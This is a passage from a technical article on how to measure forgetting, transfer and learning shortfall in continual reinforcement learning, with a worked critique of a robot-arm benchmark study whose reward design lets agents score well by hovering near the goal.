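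Studies differ on whether to include this last task in the average. Chaudhry and colleagues divide by the number of earlier tasks, which gives (60 − 10)/2 = 25 points here. Wołczyk and colleagues and *ARROW* divide by the total number of tasks, which gives 16.7. Including the last task lowers the average by a third when there are three tasks, but by only 5% when there are twenty.

Backward transfer is the average change in the scores on earlier tasks:

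BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [a(i, T) − a(i, i)], summed over tasks 1 to T − 1

In the example, backward transfer is −25 points, which is average forgetting over the same tasks with the sign reversed. The two can differ in size if a study sets negative forgetting to zero, as the main formula in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. The improvement on task 2 is then counted as zero forgetting, so average forgetting rises to 30 points while backward transfer stays at −25.

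Chaudhry and colleagues measure the drop from the agent's highest score on the task at any earlier stage. In their example, accuracy on the first of four tasks goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3 by their measure and 0.2 by the usual one, which ignores the rise to 0.8. Their measure is useful if such improvements are real, but like any measure based on a run's best score, it exaggerates forgetting when tests are noisy.

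*Dynamic Mixture* uses the best score reached during training on task i as a(i, i), and continues the sequence from the network saved at that point. That network may have been selected partly because of a lucky score, so it is safer to retest it on new episodes and use the new score.

Because forgetting can be calculated in so many ways, a forgetting score is hard to interpret without its formula. Sanati and colleagues argue more broadly that most measures suit only one setting and cannot be applied to other learning tasks or algorithms.

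### The reference gap

The reference gap is how far the agent finishes below the single-task reference, S_i − a(i, T). Subtracting a(i, i) and adding it back splits the gap in two:

S_i − a(i, T) = [S_i − a(i, i)] + [a(i, i) − a(i, T)]

reference gap = learning shortfall + forgetting

| Task | Reference gap | Learning shortfall | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
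| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 23.3 | 16.7 |

Tasks 1 and 3 have similar gaps, but task 1's comes entirely from forgetting and task 3's entirely from a failure to learn. On task 2, later improvement halved the original shortfall.

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any scores if all three terms use the same tasks and the same a(i, i). It fails if forgetting is averaged over T − 1 tasks but the gap over T, or if negative values are set to zero. It also fails if forgetting is measured from the agent's best earlier score but the shortfall is measured from its score at the end of training.

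Methods that store the parameters learned for each task have zero forgetting by design, so *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves several of them out of its forgetting table. For these methods, the whole gap to the single-task upper bound is learning shortfall.

Chaudhry and colleagues use a measure called intransigence, which is much like the learning shortfall. It is also the reference score for a task minus a(i, i), but their reference model trains jointly on the data from all tasks up to and including that one. Suppose a single-task agent reaches 80%, a jointly trained agent 70% and the sequential agent 60%. The learning shortfall is then 20 points and the intransigence 10. The other 10 points are lost by fitting several tasks into one network, and the joint agent loses them too.

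Chaudhry and colleagues worked with image classifiers, where joint training only requires keeping the old images. They accept other reference models when joint training takes too much computation. They expect a trade-off between their two measures, since a method that holds the weights close to their old values will forget less but learn new tasks less well.

### Normalised scores

A gap of 50 points on task 3 is a complete failure, because the reference is only 50 points above the floor. The same gap on task 1 would leave the agent well above the floor. *ARROW* puts tasks on a common scale by measuring each score as a fraction of the distance from floor to reference:

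q(i, j) = [a(i, j) − b_i] / [S_i − b_i]

An untrained agent scores 0 and the reference agent scores 1. Forgetting in *ARROW* is the average of q(i, i) − q(i, T) over all T tasks, and the reference gap for task i is 1 − q(i, T).

| Task | Score after own training | Final score | Reference gap | Learning shortfall | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
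| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.417 | 0.208 |

Task 3 now has the largest gap, whereas in percentage points it was task 1.

*System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) compares an agent's reward with the final reward of a single-task expert, an agent trained on one task until it stops improving. If this comparison is a ratio with no floor subtracted, task 3 scores 20/70 = 0.29 and task 1 scores 30/90 = 0.33, so the two look almost equally well preserved.

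### Forward transfer and learning curves

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on a later task. One measure of it from the score matrix is a(i, i − 1) − b_i, the agent's score on task i just before it starts training on that task, minus the floor. In the example, this is 20 points for task 2 and zero for task 3. The measure leaves out any benefit that appears only once training begins, such as faster learning.

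Wołczyk and colleagues capture that benefit by comparing learning curves. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under a curve, divided by the length of training, is the average score during training. Let A_i be this average for the sequential agent while it trains on task i, and R_i the average for the single-task agent. Then

FT_i = (A_i − R_i) / (1 − R_i)

If the single-task agent averages 0.6 and the sequential agent 0.7, forward transfer is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. An agent that learns quickly and then levels off at the reference score has positive forward transfer and no learning shortfall, so it is useful to report both measures.

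Other papers divide the same difference by other quantities. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) prints the formula with the denominator 1 − A_i, which uses the sequential agent's average. *ARROW* divides by R_i. The results for the two averages above are as follows.

| Formula | Forward transfer |
|---|---|
| Wołczyk and colleagues, (A − R)/(1 − R) | 0.25 |
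| *The Effectiveness of World Models*, (A − R)/(1 − A) | 0.33 |
| *ARROW*, (A − R)/R | 0.17 |

The formula of Wołczyk and colleagues requires scores that cannot exceed 1. Yang and colleagues adapted it to raw returns, the total reward in an episode, by replacing the 1 with the largest average found on any task. This makes forward transfer on one task depend on the scores for other tasks. Yang and colleagues also added a constant to every average to keep them all positive, but it cancels out of the formula.

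*Lifelong Learning Metrics* (2022) instead uses a ratio called relative performance, which is the lifelong learner's total score while training on a task divided by a single-task expert's total. A value above 1 means the learner improved faster than the expert, reached a higher level, or both.

*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) uses the same family of measures. To calculate relative performance on a task that comes up several times, it joins the task's training periods into one curve and compares that curve with the expert's. Forgetting appears as a dip each time training on the task resumes. If the sequence visits each task only once, relative performance cannot detect forgetting. A separate measure, performance maintenance, is negative when the agent has forgotten.

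### Agents with little to forget

An agent that barely learned a task cannot lose much of it, so poor learning can produce a low forgetting score. In the six-game Atari sequence in *ARROW*, a version of SAC had a forgetting score of 0.19, against 2.26 for DreamerV3. Yet both finished at about the level of a random agent, with average final scores of −0.01 and −0.03. *ARROW* calls SAC's low forgetting an artefact because the agent had hardly learned the games.

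A weak start can make forgetting negative. Yang and colleagues gave their agent different numbers of stored action sequences to guide its early moves. In one navigation task, the agent with all the sequences finished with an average return of −6.74 and a forgetting score of −1.31. The agent with a fifth of them had a much worse return of −23.01, but its forgetting score was −119.8, which looks far better. They suggest the second agent began so badly that it had more room to improve later. They also point out that the usual formula assumes an agent is at its best on a task when training on that task ends, which often isn't true in reinforcement learning.

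One remedy is to count only the tasks that the agent learned. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, treat a task as learned if the agent's success rate straight after training reaches a threshold. The threshold is 90% of the average best success rate of agents trained on the task from scratch, with a fixed minimum for hard tasks. They then report three figures alongside backward transfer:

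- Coverage is the share of tasks that the agent learned.
- Normalised backward transfer is the average of [a(i, T) − a(i, i)]/a(i, i) over the learned tasks.
- Threshold retention is the share of all tasks on which the agent is at or above the threshold at the end.

In the three-task example, using S_i in place of the from-scratch scores gives thresholds of 81, 72 and 63. Only task 1 qualifies, so coverage is 1/3, normalised backward transfer is (30 − 90)/90 = −0.67, and threshold retention is zero. Task 2 finishes at 70, just below its threshold, and its improvement is no longer counted.

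Lillo and Cheney tested ten methods on five grid-world tasks, each visited twice, with 20 runs per method. The table shows four of these methods. TeLAPA, their own method, stores a varied collection of policies for each task.

| Method | Backward transfer | Coverage | Normalised backward transfer | Threshold retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fourier features | −0.101 | 0.09 | −0.212 | 0.01 |
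| L2Init, a penalty that keeps weights near their initial values | −0.134 | 0.11 | −0.469 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −0.262 | 0.37 | −0.695 | 0.14 |
| TeLAPA | −0.303 | 0.50 | −0.629 | 0.25 |

TeLAPA had the worst backward transfer of the ten methods, but it also learned the most tasks and had the most tasks above the threshold at the end. The agent with deep Fourier features seemed to forget little, but it had learned fewer than a tenth of the tasks.

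Normalised backward transfer covers a different set of tasks for each method, so a method that learns only the easiest tasks may get a good score because those are also easy to remember. Comparing two methods on the tasks that both learned is fairer. Noise also biases the score, since some tasks will pass the threshold only because of a lucky test and score lower on the next one, even if the agent has forgotten nothing. Using one set of test episodes to decide which tasks count and another to measure a(i, i) removes this bias.

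### Losses that the usual averages miss

The score matrix has no entries between task switches, so it does not show a collapse in performance if the agent recovers before the next switch. Poole and colleagues propose two measures to capture such collapses. Let R(i, j) be the return on task i at the end of training on task j, let m(i, j) be the lowest return on task i in any test during training on task j, and let M_i be the highest return on task i during training on any task.

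final transfer = [R(i, j) − R(i, j − 1)] / |M_i|

worst transfer = [m(i, j) − R(i, j − 1)] / |M_i|

Suppose an agent's return on an old task is 0.80, its highest so far. During training on the next task, it falls to 0.20, then climbs back to 0.75. Final transfer is −0.06 and worst transfer is −0.75. Poole and colleagues multiply both by 10 for readability, so they would report −0.6 and −7.5. Negative values mean forgetting when task i comes before task j, and positive final transfer means forward transfer when i comes after j. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the final-transfer formula under forward transfer.

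Noise also pulls down the lowest of many scores, so worst transfer will show some loss even for a stable agent. If the agent's true success rate stays at 80% over 20 tests of ten episodes each, there is about an even chance that at least one test scores 50% or below. More frequent tests make this more likely, so worst transfer is comparable only between agents with the same test schedule. It is also best to find the minimum in each run before averaging over runs, because if runs collapse at different times, the averaged curve may show only a shallow dip.

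*ARROW* similarly takes the agent's lowest normalised score on each earlier task since it finished training on that task, and averages these minima. In the original Atari order, the *ARROW* agent's average minimum was 0.546 and its average final score was 0.553, so its scores did not collapse deeply before the end of training. DreamerV3's average minimum was −0.249, worse than a random agent's score. For the two-cycle sequence, *ARROW* also reports maximum forgetting, which is the score at the end of a task's first visit minus the last score before its second visit. It was 0.08 for the *ARROW* agent and 1.12 for DreamerV3.

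An average over tasks can also hide a collapse on one of them. If an agent loses 90 points on one of ten old tasks and nothing on the other nine, its average forgetting is 9 points, the same as for an agent that loses 9 points on each. *CFA* (2026), a study of forgetting in language models, distinguishes such cases with a worst-k curve. It sorts the tests by relative change in score and averages the k worst, for every k from one to the number of tests. If we use the point losses from this example instead of relative changes, the curve falls from 90 to 9 for the first agent and stays at 9 for the second.

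### Dividing by small numbers

Normalising divides by S_i − b_i, which magnifies noise when the reference S_i is close to the floor b_i. If a score has a standard error of 3 points, its normalised standard error is about 0.04 on a task with a range of 80 points and 0.6 on a task with a range of 5. The range is also uncertain. If the reference is 25 ± 3 and the floor is exactly 20, the range lies between 2 and 8 points, and a loss of 4 points could normalise to anything from 0.5 to 2. One such task can dominate an average over ten tasks.

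Measures that divide by a return have the same problem wherever good returns are close to zero. In the Half Cheetah task of Yang and colleagues, a simulated robot has to run at a target speed, and the reward is minus the difference between its speed and the target. A perfect agent scores zero, so the divisor in final transfer and worst transfer gets closer to zero as the best agent improves. Subtracting the floor avoids this, because an untrained agent's return is far below zero.

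The forward transfer formula of Wołczyk and colleagues exaggerates small differences at the other end of the scale, where the single-task agent does very well. If the single-task agent averages 0.95 over training and the sequential agent averages 0.90, forward transfer is −0.05/0.05 = −1, although their training curves are almost the same. The formula is undefined when the single-task agent averages exactly 1, and Wołczyk and colleagues avoid tasks that easy.

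*Lifelong Learning Metrics* offers the contrast, (x − y)/(x + y), as an alternative to the ratio x/y. For scores of zero or more, the contrast stays between −1 and 1, so no single task can dominate the average. But it does not remove the noise. Scores of 3 and 1 give a contrast of 0.5, the same as 90 and 30, even if a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

When all tasks share a unit, such as success rate, the simplest solution is to report forgetting in percentage points. If a normalised figure is needed, the total gap can be divided by the total range. In the three-task example, this gives 120/210 = 0.57 instead of 0.625, and a task with a tiny range would have little influence. A task whose reference is not clearly above its floor is better left out of the normalised average and listed separately with its raw scores.

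### Seeds, confidence intervals and the spread of the reference

The scores in a matrix are usually averages over several runs. Suppose the scores for task 1 in the example came from five sequential runs and five single-task runs.

| Run | After task 1 | Final | Forgetting | Reference (separate runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 20 | 64 | 94 |
| 2 | 90 | 35 | 55 | 88 |
| 3 | 92 | 50 | 42 | 91 |
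| 4 | 88 | 25 | 63 | 85 |
| 5 | 96 | 20 | 76 | 92 |
| Average | 90 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

Both scores used to calculate forgetting come from the same run, so the difference is calculated separately for each run. The five differences have a mean of 60 points, a standard deviation of 12.5 and a standard error of 12.5/√5 = 5.6. For five runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the mean, which gives 60 ± 16 points.

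The learning shortfall is calculated from two separate groups of runs, so their errors combine. The standard error is 2.0 points for the score after training and 1.6 for the reference, and √(2.0² + 1.6²) is about 2.6. This gives a shortfall of 0 ± 6 points. The data clearly show forgetting, but a shortfall of a few points is still possible.

The interval for an average over tasks is calculated the same way, using one average per run. Five runs of ten tasks give only five independent figures, because all the scores in a run come from the same network. Treating the 50 per-task figures as independent would make the interval much too narrow.

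The gap identity holds for means and for each run separately, but generally not for medians. In the table, the median forgetting is 63 points, but the median score after training minus the median final score is 90 − 25 = 65. *ARROW* reports medians, so its published figures may not add up exactly.

*ARROW* also gives the interquartile range, which with five runs goes from the second-lowest run to the second-highest. This range shows how much the runs differ, but it would be a weak confidence interval for the true median, which it contains only about 62% of the time. Even the full range from the lowest run to the highest contains the true median only about 94% of the time.

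Yang and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and uses more of the data than the median. But outliers may be the important runs when measuring forgetting. If an agent collapses in 4 of 20 runs, an interquartile mean over the runs drops all four. Poole and colleagues shade one standard error around their learning curves. With their ten seeds, a 95% confidence interval would be more than twice as wide.

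Wołczyk et al. and Yang et al. both calculate their intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws runs at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as before, then recalculates the measure. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. If the measure uses the single-task reference S_i, the program should redraw the single-task runs too; otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in S_i. With only five runs, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow.

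An error in the single-task reference affects some measures but not others. If the single-task runs for task 1 happened to average 80 instead of 90, the gap and the shortfall would both be 10 points too low, while forgetting in percentage points would not change. Normalised forgetting would rise from 60/80 = 0.75 to 60/70 = 0.86. The algorithms in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach* assume a single expert run per task, which leaves no way to estimate this error.

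## Worked example: ten reaching tasks for a simulated robot arm

Denker and Gepperth's CRoSS study, published in February 2026, includes a standard DQN, a sequence of ten tasks, several buffer sizes and a separate agent for each task. It reports both accuracy and reward for the same agents, and the two scores lead to very different conclusions about how much performance the agents lost.

### The tasks and the agent

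In each task, a simulated robot arm has to move its hand to a fixed goal in three-dimensional space. The ten tasks differ only in the position of the goal. Their names, such as "hammer" and "window close", come from the benchmark of Wołczyk and colleagues, but the tasks don't involve a hammer or a window.

The agent has six actions, each of which moves the hand 10 centimetres in one direction along one of the three axes. Its input is the three coordinates of the hand and the three coordinates of the goal. Because the input includes the goal, the agent can always tell which task it is doing, and no two tasks require different actions in the same state. A simple rule, such as moving along the axis on which the hand is furthest from the goal, would probably solve most of the tasks.

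An episode ends when the hand comes within 10 centimetres of the goal, or after 30 steps. Each legal move earns a reward of 1 minus the distance to the goal in metres, except the move that reaches the goal, which earns 1. An illegal move, such as one to a position the arm cannot reach, earns a small negative reward and leaves the hand where it was.

The network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. The discount factor γ is 0.8, so a reward ten steps away counts for only about a tenth of its value. The agent trains on each task for 5,000 steps and carries its weights over to the next. Its share of random moves, ε, starts at 1.0 and falls to 0.2 in decrements of 0.0002. If ε falls at every step, this takes 4,000 of the 5,000 steps.

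After each task, Denker and Gepperth tested the agent for 20 episodes on every task it had trained on. They recorded its accuracy (the share of episodes in which the hand reached the goal) and its mean reward per step.

For the single-task references, they trained a fresh DQN on each task alone, with the same configuration except for a buffer of only 200 transitions. In three runs per task, every agent reached 100% accuracy.

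### Accuracy with three buffer sizes

The sequential agents finished far below the references, though a larger buffer helped.

| Buffer size | Tasks with data in the buffer at the end | Final accuracy over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | about 11% |
| 10,000 | 2 | about 23% |
| 50,000 | 10 | about 39% |
| Single-task references | – | 100% |

The largest buffer keeps every transition from the 50,000-step run, so missing data cannot explain why its agent still failed in about 61% of its final tests.

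Denker and Gepperth acknowledge that large buffers slow the learning of new tasks, so the agent with the largest buffer may have forgotten little but learned the later tasks poorly. During the tenth task, new data make up on average about 5% of this buffer, so a batch of 32 contains on average fewer than two new transitions.

Wołczyk and colleagues found a clear case of this in 2021 with an actor-critic agent. When the agent kept all past data, its average forgetting was only 0.07, but its final success rate was 0.12. When it was trained normally, with no protection against forgetting, its forgetting was 0.73 and its final success rate was 0.05. Adding forgetting to the final success rate gives the average success rate right after training on each task, which was about 0.19 with all past data kept and 0.78 without protection. Both agents ended near zero, but the one that kept its data had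 learned little, while the unprotected one had forgotten most of what it learned.

The timing of the tests may also have lowered the scores with the largest buffer. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained a DQN and three other agents on sequences of three pole-balancing tasks. The tasks had the same physics and rewards, but each gave the agent a differently rotated version of the state. When a new task began, the agents kept training on all the earlier ones too, with equal amounts of data from each. Every type of agent still got sharply worse at earlier tasks after at least one switch, then recovered partly or completely.

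This temporary drop is called the stability gap. Pusch and colleagues could see it because they tested the agents every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each task. They repeated the experiment with 50 seeds. In their main runs they emptied the buffers at each switch and refilled them with 1,000 transitions per task, but the drop also appeared when they kept the buffers' old contents.

Denker and Gepperth tested only once per task, 5,000 steps after each switch. If an agent with the largest buffer needed longer than that to recover, its final test would have measured its accuracy during a temporary drop. Training it on all ten tasks after the sequence, with frequent tests, would show whether its accuracy was still rising.

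### Splitting the gap in accuracy

An appendix to the study contains a full score matrix for accuracy, so the gap to the references can be divided into learning shortfall and forgetting. The reference accuracy is 1 for every task. Average accuracy over the ten tasks was 0.575 when each task was tested right after its own training, and 0.325 at the end of the sequence.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Share of the gap |
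|---|---|---|---|
| Learning shortfall | 1 − 0.575 | 0.425 | 63% |
| Forgetting | 0.575 − 0.325 | 0.250 | 37% |
| Reference gap | 1 − 0.325 | 0.675 | 100% |

Nearly two thirds of the gap was already there when the agent finished training on each task. Average forgetting is slightly higher over the first nine tasks alone, at 2.5/9 = 0.28.

These averages probably rest on fewer independent results than the 20 test episodes suggest. Denker and Gepperth list varying the arm's starting posture as future work, so every episode presumably starts from the same position. The tests used a version of the environment that calculates the arm's position from geometry, without simulating physics, and has no apparent randomness. If the agent also makes no random moves during a test, its 20 episodes are identical, and each run either succeeds at a task every time or never does.

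This account fits the two averages, which correspond to exactly 23 and 13 successes out of 40 (ten tasks in each of four runs). On this reading, the agents had failed to learn in 17 cases by the end of a task's own training, and they later lost a net ten of their 23 successes. That loss is substantial, but it comes from only four networks, so another four could give a noticeably different split between failures to learn and later losses.

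Denker and Gepperth conclude that the fall in performance "is due to catastrophic forgetting rather than task difficulty". Their single-task references rule out task difficulty, because a DQN with the same configuration can learn every task. They do not show that forgetting explains the whole gap, since an agent that never learned the seventh task in the sequence would also fall short of the reference for that task.

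They could reply that they use "forgetting" for all the harm done by training in sequence, and the whole gap of 0.675 may well be such harm. They make this broader claim when discussing a different benchmark, object pushing, where they attribute any loss to "the sequential nature of learning". That wording also fits the reaching results better. But someone choosing a remedy still needs to know how much of the gap comes from losing what was learned earlier and how much from other effects of training in sequence.

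The shortfall could also hide some forgetting. An agent might master a task after 3,000 steps and forget it before the test at 5,000, since a DQN's choices can change from one update to the next. The score matrix would then record a failure to learn. Tests every few hundred steps would show whether this had happened.

Another possible reply is that 0.25 is a net figure. If the agent improved at some old tasks during later training, those gains offset part of the losses on others, so the total loss could have been larger than 0.25. Measuring forgetting on each task separately would show how much larger.

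Denker and Gepperth report near-perfect success on the early tasks, so 5,000 steps were enough to learn a task when the network had trained on few or no others before it. This counts against blaming the settings for the shortfall, and the failures to learn must have occurred mainly in the later tasks.

The accuracy matrix's caption gives no buffer size, so it is unclear which agent the matrix describes. Its final average of 32.5% matches none of the reported accuracies of 11%, 23% and 39%. Denker and Gepperth mention a buffer of 20,000 in two places, and 32.5% lies between the results for 10,000 and 50,000, so the matrix may come from the agent with the 20,000 buffer. This is only a guess, and the split should not be applied to the other buffer sizes.

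### The same agents scored by reward

The agents' performance seems to have fallen very little when measured by reward. The table gives the mean reward per step for the agent with a buffer of 5,000, whose final accuracy was about 11%.

| Task | Single-task reference | After own training | End of sequence | End minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
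| 3 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.43 | −0.34 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 | +0.05 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 | +0.07 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 | +0.06 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.647 | 0.633 | 0.593 | −0.054 |

The final average is only about 8% below the reference, while accuracy is about 89 points below it. On four tasks, the agent finished above its supposed upper bound, but it cannot have performed well on all four. Its accuracy over the ten tasks was 11%, so even if all its successes came on these four, it would have failed at them more than 70% of the time.

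This happens because of how the reward combines with the end of an episode. Suppose the goal is 65 centimetres away along one axis. An agent that heads straight for it is 55, 45, 35, 25, 15 and then 5 centimetres away after successive steps, and the last distance is within the 10-centimetre margin. Its rewards are 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 1, and the episode ends. Two other agents start the same way but stop short of the goal and move back and forth until the 30 steps run out.

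| Behaviour | Steps | Accuracy | Mean reward per step | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 6 | 100% | 0.71 | 4.25 |
| Hovers 15 to 25 cm away | 30 | 0% | 0.77 | 23.2 |
| Hovers 35 to 45 cm away | 30 | 0% | 0.59 | 17.8 |

The successful agent has a lower mean than the one that hovers nearby, because the steps it took while still far away make up most of its short episode. The agent that hovers nearby takes the same early steps, but its episode lasts 30 steps and it earns about 0.8 on each of the later ones. An agent can therefore score higher than a successful reference without reaching the goal. Even the agent that stays about 40 centimetres away scores 0.59, the same as the average in the study. The published averages do not show whether the arm hovered, but a record of its distance from the goal at the end of each test would.

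*Meta-World* (2019), the collection of robot-arm tasks from which Wołczyk and colleagues chose theirs, avoids this problem by defining a separate measure of success for each task, typically based on the distance between an object and its goal. The paper notes that the size of the reward does not directly indicate how successful an agent is.

The reward may also have affected what the agents learned. From 15 centimetres away, finishing earns 1 and nothing more. Moving back and forth between 25 and 15 centimetres earns 0.75, then 0.85, and so on. With γ at 0.8, the discounted total is

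(0.75 + 0.8 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 4.0

as long as the time limit is far off. An agent that maximised this total exactly would stay outside the goal.

Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026), in *SCoCaT*, prove a general result of this kind for tasks such as docking a spacecraft. If a position just outside the goal gives a reward at every step, and entering the goal ends the episode with no further reward, then staying outside is a local optimum. Here the goal gives a reward of 1, so hovering must earn a discounted total of more than 1. With this discount factor, an average of more than 0.2 per step is enough.

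In experiments by Arora and colleagues, safety limits near the goal added to the agent's incentive to stay away. An agent trained with those limits to dock a small simulated satellite entered the docking corridor in 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task. When they added a separate reward for each step spent correctly docked, the agent completed the task in 79.4% of episodes.

All of Denker and Gepperth's single-task agents nevertheless reached their goals, which is puzzling. They may not have learned the values accurately enough to discover that hovering yielded more reward. Alternatively, the program may have kept adding the value of the next state after an episode had ended, which would raise the goal's estimated value far above 1. A final reward of 5 would remove the incentive to hover, because hovering can yield at most 0.9 per step, or 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in total.

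The simplest correction that changes only the measurement is to give a successful agent a reward of 1 for each unused step, as if it had stayed at the goal. The direct agent in the table would then score (4.25 + 24)/30 = 0.94, above the 0.77 of the agent hovering nearby.

### What the reward tables still show

The choice of score changes the ranking of the buffer sizes as well. The averages below come from the study's three reward tables.

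| Buffer size | Final accuracy | Mean reward after own training | Final mean reward | Lowest entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 11% | 0.633 | 0.593 | −1.32 |
| 10,000 | about 23% | 0.622 | 0.580 | −1.32 |
| 50,000 | about 39% | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.49 |

Increasing the buffer from 5,000 to 10,000 transitions doubled accuracy but slightly lowered the final reward. With the largest buffer, the average reward rose after training on each task, so forgetting measured by reward is negative, at −0.02. The agent with this buffer still failed most of its tests, although a reader with only this table might conclude that the buffer had eliminated forgetting and left the agent within about 2% of its reference.

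The last column is more informative, because a very low reward means the arm behaved badly whether or not it usually reaches the goal. With a buffer of 5,000, the third task's reward was 0.69 after the sixth task, then −1.18, −0.34 and −1.32 after the next three, and 0.64 after the tenth. With a buffer of 10,000, the reward also fell to −1.32 after the ninth task and recovered after the tenth. With the largest buffer, every entry stayed close to 0.5 or above.

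These collapses make the final average depend heavily on where the sequence stops. After nine tasks, the agent with the smallest buffer averaged a reward of 0.35 on those tasks, 46% below the references. After the tenth task, it averaged 0.60 on the same nine, 8% below the references. Most of this increase comes from the third task.

The recovery resembles the stability gap, but the cause must be different. Pusch and colleagues kept training their agents on the old tasks, whereas the buffer of 5,000 held no data from the third task during training on the tenth. That training probably happened to move the arm in a direction that also suited the third goal. Since the final accuracy was so low, the higher reward does not mean the agent had relearned the task.

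A reward of −1.32 is also hard to explain by distance. The hand would have to average 2.3 metres from the goal, too far for an arm modelled on the Franka Emika Panda, which reaches less than a metre. The arm may have repeated an illegal move that carried a penalty larger than the "small negative reward" in the description.

### How well the first of 150 tasks survives

For two longer sequences, Denker and Gepperth tracked only the agent's performance on the first task. This leaves out most of the score matrix but gives a clean measure of forgetting, because no earlier task could have impaired the agent's learning of the first one.

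In the line-following benchmark, a two-wheeled robot follows a coloured line and has to switch on the correct one of six lights. The 150 tasks differ in the colours of the lines. The robot earns 1 per step for the correct light and loses 1 for a wrong one, and it earns up to 1 more for keeping the line's edge centred in the camera image. The object-pushing benchmark has 125 tasks in which the robot drives towards an object. It earns 10 for touching an object it should push and loses 10 for touching one it should leave alone.

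The table shows rewards on the first task, per step for line following and per episode for pushing. In the simplest versions, a fixed program does part of the steering and the robot receives simplified sensor data.

| Benchmark | After task 1 | 5 | 10 | 70 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line following, default | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.05 | −0.21 | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| Line following, simplest | 1.59 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 0.33 | −0.75 | −0.32 |
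| Object pushing, default | 11.8 | 11.9 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.1 | 4.0 |
| Object pushing, simplest | 13.8 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 | −1.2 | −1.7 |

In default line following, the reward per step fell by 1.95. A robot that followed the line perfectly but always switched on the wrong light would score 0, so a final score of −0.54 means the robot had lost the skill.

Forgetting was gradual at first, although the buffer held only 15,000 transitions. By the end of the tenth task, the buffer should have contained no data from the first task's tracks, yet the robot still scored 1.05 in the default version and 1.49 in the simplest. Practising similar tasks may have preserved the skill for a while. In the benchmark's standard design, each task consists of four tracks and the next task replaces only one, so the robot keeps practising some of the first task's tracks until the fourth task.

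In object pushing, the starting score of 11.8 matches the reference scores for objects the robot should leave alone. A robot that drove into such an object would earn roughly 11 − 10 = 1. The scores of −2.0 and −1.1 are close to the expected score for a robot that had learned to push everything and sometimes lost sight of the object.

The score's rise from −1.1 to 4.0 at the end of the default version could come from a recent task that resembled the first, or from chance, since each figure is an average of only three runs. Reporting only the last score would make forgetting look milder than it was for much of the sequence.

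### Controlling the joints directly

In eight further tasks, the agent sets the angles of the arm's seven joints one at a time instead of moving the hand directly. It receives a reward only after setting the last joint, so it cannot hover. The reward is 1 if the hand is at the goal and otherwise 1 minus the remaining distance, so a higher reward always means the hand finished closer.

With five possible angles per joint, every single-task agent reached the goal. When the tasks were trained in sequence, the average reward was 0.71 right after training on each task and 0.52 at the end. The final average is 0.48 below the single-task upper bound, with 0.29 due to learning shortfall and 0.19 to forgetting. The shortfall is also the larger part in the accuracy matrix for the ten reaching tasks.

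Performance on some tasks improved after the agent had started training on later ones. The sixth task's reward rose from 0.52 to 1.0 during training on the seventh, then fell back to 0.52 during training on the eighth. Testing only at the end would show no change. The first task's reward fell from 1.0 to 0.02, which puts the hand about a metre from the goal.

These results are weak evidence about DQNs, because Denker and Gepperth describe the learning method as similar to REINFORCE. REINFORCE adjusts the probability of each action directly, according to the total reward of the episode, rather than choosing actions by their estimated values as a DQN does. It also normally learns only from fresh data. Some captions nevertheless describe the agent as a DQN with a replay buffer.

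With nine possible angles per joint, only two of the eight single-task agents succeeded, and their average reward was 0.73. The goals were still reachable, because the nine evenly spaced angles include all five original angles. But the number of possible arm positions rose from 5⁷ = 78,125 to 9⁷, or about 4.8 million. At seven steps per episode, 20,000 training steps allow about 2,900 attempts. Denker and Gepperth report that success depended strongly on lucky exploration.

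An agent trained on this version's tasks in sequence that also finished at 0.73 would match the single-task agents, but compared with a perfect score of 1, it would seem to have lost 27% of its performance. Results from the five-angle version cannot be used as references here, even though the goals are the same.

### Conflicting details in the paper

Anyone who wants to reuse these numbers has to choose between several conflicting descriptions.

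| Detail | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest buffer for the reaching tasks | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Runs of the reaching sequence | three | four |
| Later tests in line following | after tasks 50, 90 and 130 | after tasks 70 and 120 |
| Last test in object pushing | after task 125 | after task 150 |
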